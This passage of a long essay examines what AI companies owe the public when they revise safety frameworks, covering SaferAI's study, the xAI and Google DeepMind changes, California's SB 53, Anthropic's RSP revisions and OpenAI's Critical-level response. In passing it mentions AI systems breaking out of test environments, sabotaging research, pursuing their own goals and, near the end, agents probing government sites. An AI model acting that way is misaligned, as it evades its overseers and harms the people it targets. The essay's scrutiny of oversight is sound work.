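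Scanlon's objection to the practice account is weaker for a published framework than for a private promise. The company addressed everybody, so no single person can release or forgive it. Many parties seem entitled to complain, including rival companies that bear the expense of keeping to their own frameworks and so make all frameworks more credible. But Rawls's account needs an established practice, and this one is new and unevenly followed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six companies that committed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish frameworks and had not done so.

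The accounts also disagree about a speaker with a bad record. Scanlon discusses a "profligate pal" who has broken so many promises that nobody believes his next one. If the obligation comes from the expectation, he appears to have no obligation to keep it. By the same reasoning, a company that revised its rule after every break-out would owe people less each time. A practice account avoids this result because it bases the obligation on the company's use of the practice, whether or not anyone believes the company.

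### Reserving the right to revise

All twelve frameworks that METR compared describe how the company will update them. A company might therefore claim that it never promised anything. Scanlon accepts this kind of defence. As Lewinsohn notes, he does not hold people to an assurance if they expressly reserved the right to change their minds.

How much of a promise a reservation cancels depends on its terms. In one of Lewinsohn's examples, a man promises a friend to keep a secret unless his wife asks where he has been. The exception narrows his promise, but he still breaks it if he tells a colleague. Similarly, a company could promise to halt after a break-out unless it had first published a revised rule and its reasons. It would be free to revise the rule, but it would break its promise if it neither halted nor published. If a company reserves the right to change its rule at any moment and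 for any reason, it has promised at most to follow the rule until it changes it.

The reservation also has to reach the people whom the company reassured. If an executive tells a newspaper that the company "will not" release a dangerous model, and the right to revise appears only on the last page of a long document, the newspaper's readers have received an unconditional assurance. Even someone who states a reservation openly may still owe something. Lewinsohn imagines Jacob adding that he would find it demeaning to owe his father a choice that ought to be his own. Jacob would then have no obligation to stay, but he would still be trying to convince his father completely that he will not enlist. If he succeeds, he has a reason to tell his father when his plans change, because his father learned from the disclaimer that Jacob was free to choose, but not that he would conceal the choice.

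### After a justified change

Suppose the council promised the resident a bus, but on the night of the flood the hospital needs it to move patients. The council is right to send it there, and Principle F allows for special justifications. It should still call the resident, tell her why and pay for a taxi, because the hospital's need doesn't justify leaving her waiting at the stop.

Notice is useful only if it comes in time. If the resident needs two hours to find a lift, a call one hour before the water arrives does her little good. Legislators may need months to write a law they had thought unnecessary, and customers may need weeks to change suppliers. A company that relaxes its criterion just before a release gives neither group time to adapt. It also loses the chance to hear objections before acting on the change.

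An explanation helps people judge what else they can expect. A resident who learns that the bus went to the hospital can still rely on the council in ordinary floods, while one who hears nothing has to wonder whether it ever meant to send a bus. The explanation also has to cite something new. Thomas Hobbes, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, held that someone who fears the other party to a covenant will not perform is released only if the fear arises from something that happened after they made it, since whatever did not stop him from promising should not excuse him from performing. Companies that agreed with one another to halt could not, by the same reasoning, excuse themselves by citing a distrust of rivals that they already felt when they signed.

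Redress is harder to arrange. Often nobody can identify the people who lost by relying on a company's rule, and money is of little use to a legislature that shelved a bill because of it. The company can sometimes offer a substitute that serves the same purpose as the rule it dropped. In the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, but that it would then also acknowledge the overall level of risk and "invest significantly" in making the case to the American government for regulation. Such lobbying pursues the same aim as the safeguards, but it protects people only if the government acts.

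### The commentator

A columnist is in a different position from a company if she wrote years ago that she would be alarmed if an AI system broke out of its test environment. Hardly anyone asked her for an assurance, and probably nobody relied on one. She also cannot have bound herself to be alarmed, because her alarm should depend on the evidence, and if she now has good grounds for thinking break-outs harmless, she ought to be calm.

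But readers also treat her reactions as evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that an incident signals real danger. He believes that the columnist, who named her trigger in advance, stays calm after 90% of harmless incidents and only 30% of dangerous ones. When she stays calm, he should lower his estimate to about 8%. But if she moves her trigger after every incident, she would have stayed calm whatever happened, and his estimate should have stayed at 20%. She has misled him without stating anything false, even if he never acts on his belief.

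She can prevent this in a sentence or two by writing that she once named break-outs as her trigger and that one has happened, and explaining why she no longer thinks they indicate danger. Readers can then decide how much to trust her present calm. Alexander did something similar on behalf of many people when he set the danger signs of 2010 beside the excuses that followed.

This duty has limits, since nobody can keep track of every casual remark she has made in fifteen years. It is stronger for a commentator who relies on her record for credibility. If she reminds readers of the warnings that came true, she should also mention the triggers she gave up, because leaving them out makes her judgement look better than it is.

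### Silent changes in company frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, at the non-profit SaferAI, assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, taken mainly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs its decisions. A company could score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". Two researchers scored the frameworks and two others reviewed the scores. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' provisions for each criterion would have scored 51%.

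Two of the companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks during the study, and Stelling and colleagues found that both had weakened some commitments without clear justification. In February 2025 xAI promised to have outside teams test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. It had also promised to immediately notify law enforcement, but the revised framework says only that it "may notify" them. Google DeepMind had counted a model as dangerous if it could substantially speed up AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The new version omits the figure and the dates. It also replaces the names of three oversight bodies with "appropriate governance function", and lets the company justify a release by comparing the risk a model adds with that of competitors' models.

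Some of these changes may have been sensible. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have found a commitment badly calibrated, or may have simplified a document while strengthening what it does in practice. But they object that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has adapted its commitments or weakened them, and that this matters most when a change comes close to an important release.

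xAI can say that its February document was only a draft. That is a fair answer to anyone who accuses it of breaking a promise, since a draft declares an intention at most. But people who read the draft could reasonably expect to hear why its terms had gone. According to Stelling and colleagues, the draft contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded those for hacking, and the final framework in August did not include them.

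Stelling and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's limitations. They read only the frameworks, so a company's score can be higher or lower than its practices deserve. They recorded whether a commitment was present but not how good it was, and the scoring involved judgement. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The study gives G42's governance score as 38% in one place and 42% in another, so small differences in scores mean little. Its lists of changes at xAI and Google DeepMind include only weakenings, so they do not show whether either framework became weaker overall. The finding about wording is more reliable than the scores because anyone can check it by comparing the two versions of each framework.

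Julian Watchorn and Kirsten Frederiksen of Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights campaign group, examined one of Google's changes more closely. By their account, a model reached the first threshold for hacking under the February 2025 version if its help cut attackers' costs to a tenth or less. The September version refers instead to additional expected harm "at severe scale". Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November, reportedly solved 11 of 12 hard challenges from the older set of tests, on which earlier models had solved six, and none of 13 in a new and harder set. Watchorn and Frederiksen suggest that the model may have reached the old threshold, although it did not reach the new one.

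Google said it introduced the new tests because the old ones would soon be too easy to measure progress. A score of 11 out of 12 supports this. But a harder test cannot show whether the model had crossed the earlier threshold. Google could have settled this by applying both definitions to the model and publishing both results. Any company that revises a threshold shortly before a release can do the same with little extra work, since it has already tested the model.

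### Legal duties to explain a change

California now requires some AI developers to justify material changes to their frameworks. The governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, after xAI and Google DeepMind had made their changes. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the bill's main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* gives them 30 days to publish the new version "clearly and conspicuously", with "a justification for that modification".

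This gives the public a legal claim to notice and an explanation, but the notice may come late. A company could lower a threshold, release a model the next day and publish its reasons four weeks later. The provision also sets no standard for the justification. But a false justification could break the law, which, according to the law firm ZwillGen, prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, how they manage them, or whether they comply with their own frameworks.

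Stelling and colleagues report that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. The fine also gives companies a motive to write vaguely, since a company that "may" notify the police cannot violate its framework by failing to. The duty to justify changes discourages a company from weakening a firm commitment it has already published, because it would have to explain publicly why it is replacing "will" with "may", but a company that was vague from the start has no such change to justify.

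Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers answer first to a regulator. They can show compliance with the AI Act by signing the Code, which requires them to give the EU AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. A regulator that holds successive versions can compare them and ask questions that a newspaper reader cannot. New York's RAISE Act, another state law on advanced AI, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

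### Does a duty to explain reward eloquence?

A sceptic may doubt that any of this does much good. Large companies employ good writers who can produce a thoughtful essay for whatever change the company wants, while a small firm with a better reason may express it clumsily. Anthropic published extensive reasoning when it removed its commitment to pause unilaterally, but people who had counted on that commitment still lost it.

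The sceptic is largely right that a convincing written justification is weak evidence that a change is sound. Suppose companies can write one for 95% of their sound changes and 90% of their unsound ones. A reader who initially thought a change was equally likely to be sound or unsound should be only 51% confident that it is sound after reading a convincing justification.

Facts that a company cannot choose are stronger evidence. Suppose that four in five unsound changes, but only one in five sound ones, move a model awaiting release from above a threshold to below it. A reader who starts out 50% confident that a change is sound should become 80% confident if she learns that it moves no such model. A law could therefore require specific answers instead of a general justification, which gives a skilful writer much more room to make an unsound change look sound. The company would give the old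 and new wording, list the models that would meet each version, and say what it had learned since it wrote the old one.

Essays have some value too, because people can hold a company to the reasons it gives. If it says it is dropping a safeguard because its rivals lack one, people can ask for the safeguard back when the rivals adopt it. Readers also learn from even a badly argued notice that a commitment has been dropped. Without one, people who had relied on xAI's February draft could find this out only by comparing it with the August version line by line.

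## Two company frameworks put to the test in 2026

Unlike xAI, Anthropic publishes a change log with its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, so its revisions are easier to follow. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, describes the policy as the first framework of its kind.

### From the 2023 pause to the competitor clause

The first version, from September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and more capable models needed higher levels. Anthropic would pause training or delay release if it became able to build models that it could not yet protect. The policy described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined. Anthropic promised to write the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below, but dropped this commitment in March 2025.

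The pause had one narrow exception. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to prevent it. Version 2, of October 2024, widened this exception, which appears in a footnote to section 7.1.7 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last edition of version 2. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so seriously endangered the world. The rival no longer had to be a bad actor. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. In the formula for the action threshold, e would be low because a pause by Anthropic alone would avert only a small part of the possible loss.

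Version 2 also changed a trigger. In 2023, a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help required stricter safeguards. From October 2024, it required only further tests and faster preparation. Anthropic said it had chosen the original trigger while still developing a better sense of the threats, and that it no longer thought the abilities described in that trigger required ASL-3. This changed the evidential link, and in the log Anthropic states its new belief without giving the evidence for it.

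Another change made the policy stricter by requiring Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold, or else treat the model as having crossed it. When Anthropic made all these changes, none of its models required more than ASL-2, so it was not excusing a model that had already met a trigger.

### The insiders of May 2025

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which protects a model's weights (the numbers needed to run it) from theft. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders, defined as anyone who had lasting access to systems that process weights or could request temporary access. Later that month it activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, for Claude Opus 4.

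The timing matters because easing the standard made a pause less likely. If a model required ASL-3 security and Anthropic had not yet implemented it, Anthropic could not train another model of equal or greater ability.

Anthropic gave a factual argument for the change. The biological danger comes from many people using an unguarded model, and they are more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats all the model's safeguards, than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights anyway. As for the danger of AI systems automating AI research, Anthropic was mainly worried about sabotage by the systems themselves, which doesn't require theft.

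If jailbreaks make theft by employees unimportant, they should also make theft by criminal gangs unimportant, yet Anthropic kept gangs within the standard. The small number of employees is a better reason to treat them differently, but Anthropic could have considered that in 2024, and it reported no new discovery in the log. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, later wrote that some people had understood ASL-3 security to cover technically skilled employees with authorised access, and that protecting against them would have been unrealistic in the time available. If that was part of the reason for the change, Anthropic relaxed its standard partly because it could not meet a harder one, and a pause is of little use if it lapses for that reason. The narrower standard may still have been the right one, since protection against insiders takes effort that could go into stopping jailbreaks.

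### Version 3.0 and the end of the unilateral pause

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

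Anthropic now argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe. The old footnote had assumed only that strict safeguards at Anthropic would do little good if a rival had none. If the new claim is right, e is negative, and no probability of danger is high enough to justify pausing alone. The claim is hard to check because it depends on how much Anthropic's safety research is worth and whether its pause would move governments to act.

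Anthropic now separates what it will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It will keep its ASL-3 protections, publish regular reports on the risks of its models, and maintain a public list of safety goals it describes as "not hard commitments". Security strong enough to resist well-resourced states has become a recommendation for the industry. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

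Anthropic still promises to delay development of a "highly capable" model in two situations. In February, "highly capable" meant able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The first situation is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The delay then lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, and it has not yet matched them.

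Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could lower if rivals were lax, and now starts from weaker ones, which it will raise if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic knows little about its rivals, as it expects to in many cases. In those cases version 2 kept the strict safeguards in place, whereas version 3 lets the company proceed.

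Anthropic changed the response more than any other part of the criterion. It kept a list of dangerous capabilities but no longer promised to stop when a model had one of them and the safeguards were not ready. It made this change before declaring any of the higher thresholds met, though it acknowledged that its models had clearly approached some of these and that it could not tell whether they had passed them. Karnofsky wrote that the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to secure the models against states in that time without a pause or something equally drastic. Anthropic thus changed the rule largely because it expected to reach the thresholds and did not want to respond as it had promised.

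### The case for the change

Anthropic gave three reasons why the old policy was hard to keep: test results were too ambiguous to persuade outsiders of the danger, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company could hardly meet the requirements at the higher levels. For example, the research organisation RAND had described its own strictest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible" in a report.

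Since Anthropic had never properly defined ASL-4 and ASL-5, it could have defined them so that compliance was easy. It said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. This is a strong reply to anyone who judges a company only by whether it follows the wording of its policy, because with an easy definition the pause rule would have stayed in the policy and no outsider could have shown that Anthropic had broken it.

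Ambiguity about the danger is a weaker reason than it seems, because version 2 already required Anthropic to treat a model as over the threshold if it could not show otherwise. Ambiguity matters more for how others would respond to a pause. If Anthropic stopped without convincing evidence of danger, rivals and governments would be less likely to follow, and Karnofsky expected most to see it as crying wolf.

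Karnofsky gave a different account of what had prompted the revision. In his view, it mainly corrected design flaws in the original, which he had always regarded as a first attempt. He did not think current systems posed a high risk of catastrophe, and he said the poor prospects for regulation were not recent news. He thought people should judge each change on its merits instead of presuming that any loosening was wrong.

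The most serious flaw he described concerns incentives. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down on its own, which would badly hurt the company and, he believed, do little good for the public. He felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track, but he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions.

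A weaker response can therefore protect people better than a stronger one. Suppose a pause would avert 500 of a possible loss of 1,000, but assessors are under so much pressure that they declare only 40% of real crossings. The pause then averts 200 on average. A milder response that would avert 300, and that assessors would declare necessary in 90% of real crossings, averts 270 on average. But if the milder response would avert only 200, its average is 180, and the pause is better even with the distorted assessments. Karnofsky's argument so depends on how much protection the new reports and goals provide.

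Anthropic could also have kept the same response but let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, so that the company's reluctance to pause would matter less. Version 3.0 provides for outside reviewers, but requires them only when a risk report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report. Karnofsky replied that outside review was still experimental, that suitable reviewers without conflicts of interest were hard to find, and that Anthropic was already trying it voluntarily.

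### Had everyone been warned?

Karnofsky also argued that the idea of such policies had allowed for exceptions from the start. METR, which developed the idea with him in 2023, had asked in its original outline what would happen if cautious companies slowed down while incautious ones rushed ahead. It suggested that a company might continue if the risk from others was unacceptably high and the company had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. In his writing on if-then commitments, Karnofsky had proposed a clause letting a company stop complying if someone who was not complying was close to building more capable models.

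These passages are good evidence that he had not changed his mind about unilateral pauses. They are weaker support for what Anthropic did, because they show that people had foreseen the problem of rivals when they designed the rule. Anthropic's footnote allowed an exception when a particular rival became dangerous. In February 2026 Anthropic set aside the pause without identifying such a rival, and said that the situation it feared had not arisen. It therefore changed the rule for a reason that the old rule had accepted only under certain conditions, even though those conditions did not hold.

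A company that used METR's exception was also supposed to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks this language was too strong, because a company may be unable to show either that the risk is low or that it is high. Version 3.0 keeps a milder form of these duties. If Anthropic finds that the industry's risk is high and defends its own decision partly by comparison with rivals, it must publish the comparison and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body it consults on the policy, must approve the report.

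Anthropic could have kept the old rule and used the exception when needed. Karnofsky thought this would have left staff working to two incompatible plans and taught other companies that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic would have had a motive to argue that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. It still has that motive under version 3, though, since it can defend a release by pointing to the risk that others create.

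### A commitment that its maker can revise

Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where people debate AI safety, objected that a company has not committed itself to pause if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. In his view, whether Anthropic would pause really depended on whether its leaders thought pausing was a good idea, and the policy had never stated that condition. He said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would hold the company to its commitments even if it later wanted to abandon them.

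Much of this dispute concerns what Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, wrote in 2023. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear" and in large bold type on the second page. After version 3.0 came out, he said he had claimed only that the lines were clear, not that Anthropic would never move them. His distinction is sound, but a reader in 2023 had little reason to draw it. Someone who asks whether a company will stop wants to know what it will do, and a clear line does not settle that if the company is likely to move it.

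"Whenever it likes" overstates how easily Anthropic could revise its rule. The board had to approve any change after consulting the Trust, and the company had to publish the new text. Karnofsky began pushing for the revision in February 2025, and the process took a year. These requirements make casual changes unlikely, but they don't protect outsiders if the company's leaders and board agree that the rule no longer suits the company.

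Another critic, who writes as aysja, rejected the description of version 3.0 as a natural step for a "living document". The critic argued that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the if-then structure, which many had regarded as the main purpose of the policy. Karnofsky answered that a completely new kind of risk management should change dramatically, as other projects of his had. He also said he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what, or who had made important plans based on those promises.

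Zvi Mowshowitz took a middle position in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on his blog thezvi. He thought that since Anthropic was not going to keep its promises, it was right to say so in advance, which was much better than changing the policy just before a release. But he also held that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on, and that a good reason for breaking a promise does not spare a company the consequences. One consequence, he thought, was that people should now call Anthropic's plans statements of intent rather than commitments.

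His post also includes some of the detail that Karnofsky found lacking. Ruben Bloom recalled that in 2022 Anthropic employees had told him not to worry because the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. After it did, the policy became the reason to trust it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Anthropic had used its commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and promote voluntary rules when governments were more willing to adopt binding ones.

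Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted by thezvi, conceded that much of the original text and many statements by staff had presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they turned out to be, and said this reflected "pretty poor judgement". He agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment. But he denied that Anthropic had meant to weaken regulation, because he thought the point of trying out such rules voluntarily was to help turn them into law.

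The exchange bears on what counts as a reservation. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards, but the 2025 edition put this in a footnote on page 13, whereas the first edition had put the promise to pause in bold type near the front. Even if a lawyer would have found the footnote, critics who felt assured by the bold type have a fair complaint on most theories of promising.

These critics complain that Anthropic should never have made the promise, or should have said how conditional it was. This complaint does not depend on whether Anthropic should have kept the old rule, so arguing that the new policy is better does not answer it. Habryka called the old rule unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, although he also thought the company should stop scaling for other reasons. Mowshowitz wrote that essentially nobody wanted Anthropic to go through with a senseless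 pause merely because it had said it would.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Some of the changes added safeguards. In April it wrote that it would "strongly consider pausing" even in situations its promises to delay did not cover, and it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The sentence about pausing commits Anthropic to very little, but it corrects the impression that the company would pause only in the listed situations.

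Other revisions changed the triggers. In February, Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons was a model that could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support to make weapons far deadlier than COVID-19. In May, Anthropic changed the threshold to a model that could substitute for scarce human experts. To meet it, the model would have to enable a well-funded team to design and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

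The new threshold is lower in that it covers weapons whose effects are merely comparable to COVID-19, but higher in that a model that gave a team significant help without replacing the specialist could have met the February wording but not the May wording. Anthropic explained only that the new version would "better track the threat model of concern". It would have been much more informative to list which of its models met each wording.

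Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research more than once. In 2025, it had two thresholds. A model reached the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and the company then had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of AI systems pursuing their own goals. Version 3.0 kept only the higher threshold. By version 3.4, in July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) counted that threshold as met if either models could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or AI progress had, plausibly because of automation, reached double both its previous best sustained rate and the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect.

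In the July log, Anthropic explained a difficult hypothetical case. AI systems used to improve ninefold a year and would now improve only threefold a year without help from AI, but AI research tools keep the pace at ninefold. By Anthropic's measure, the tools have doubled the rate of progress, because the same ninefold improvement would take two years without them. But Anthropic would not count the threshold as met, because progress is no faster than before. It argued that the trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold was meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration.

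This is a real explanation, and it can be disputed. If AI systems are doing most of the research, they have more opportunities for sabotage whether or not progress speeds up. Anthropic has a separate threshold for that danger, which weakens the objection but does not remove it, because the two thresholds call for different responses. The definition also matters because, since version 3.0, a model has counted as "highly capable" only if it crosses the threshold for automated research. Both remaining promises to delay and the requirement of outside review apply only to such models, so narrowing the threshold also postpones the point at which they apply.

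Anthropic has also slowed down when no threshold required it. After the summer's security incidents, it halted the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. Mowshowitz had promised in thezvi to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period to its own significant disadvantage. A partial halt of a few weeks hardly meets that description, but it is slight evidence against the view that the company will never give anything up.

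### OpenAI at the Critical level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. OpenAI said it would halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified the safeguards and security controls that level requires.

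A finding that a model was Critical therefore did not forbid its release. It called for a halt until OpenAI had written a standard, and OpenAI would also decide whether it had met that standard.

The framework also has a competitor clause. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's footnote, but if the rival's safeguards are weak, OpenAI can still lower its own a long way.

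In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it announced stricter requirements for training and monitoring. At the start of September it classified Astra as Critical. Within days it began to release the model, but only a small group of testers could use its full hacking abilities.

OpenAI did not change the trigger, and it declared that Astra had met it. If the August requirements count as the missing standard, OpenAI also followed the letter of its rule on how to respond, because it stated what the level required before continuing. Otherwise, it reinterpreted a halt as a set of restrictions. The first reading fits the wording better, because the framework specified little about how demanding the standard had to be, but someone who read the word "halt" in 2025 could reasonably have expected more.

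OpenAI had known since April 2025 that it would need this standard, but it set out the requirements only once it had a particular model that needed to meet them. That is when a company is most tempted to require only what it can already do. Anthropic faced a similar gap at ASL-4 and gave up the pause rather than adopt an easy definition, whereas OpenAI kept its rule. OpenAI's requirements may be demanding, but outsiders cannot tell from the rule alone. The revision of the framework that it promised in August will help them only if it specifies what Critical safeguards must achieve.

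Karnofsky argues that companies avoid declaring a threshold met when the consequences are expensive. OpenAI declared its most severe threshold met, but this is weak evidence against him. The break-in at Hugging Face had made the ability hard to deny, and OpenAI still released the model within days of the declaration.

Later events are a better test of the safeguards. In late September OpenAI halted training of its latest models for 11 days after its agents had probed American government sites. Safeguards at the Critical level have to work during development, so the halt suggests that OpenAI's safeguards had been less adequate than it believed. It also shows that the company was willing to stop again after releasing Astra, when it no longer had to stop in order to release the model.
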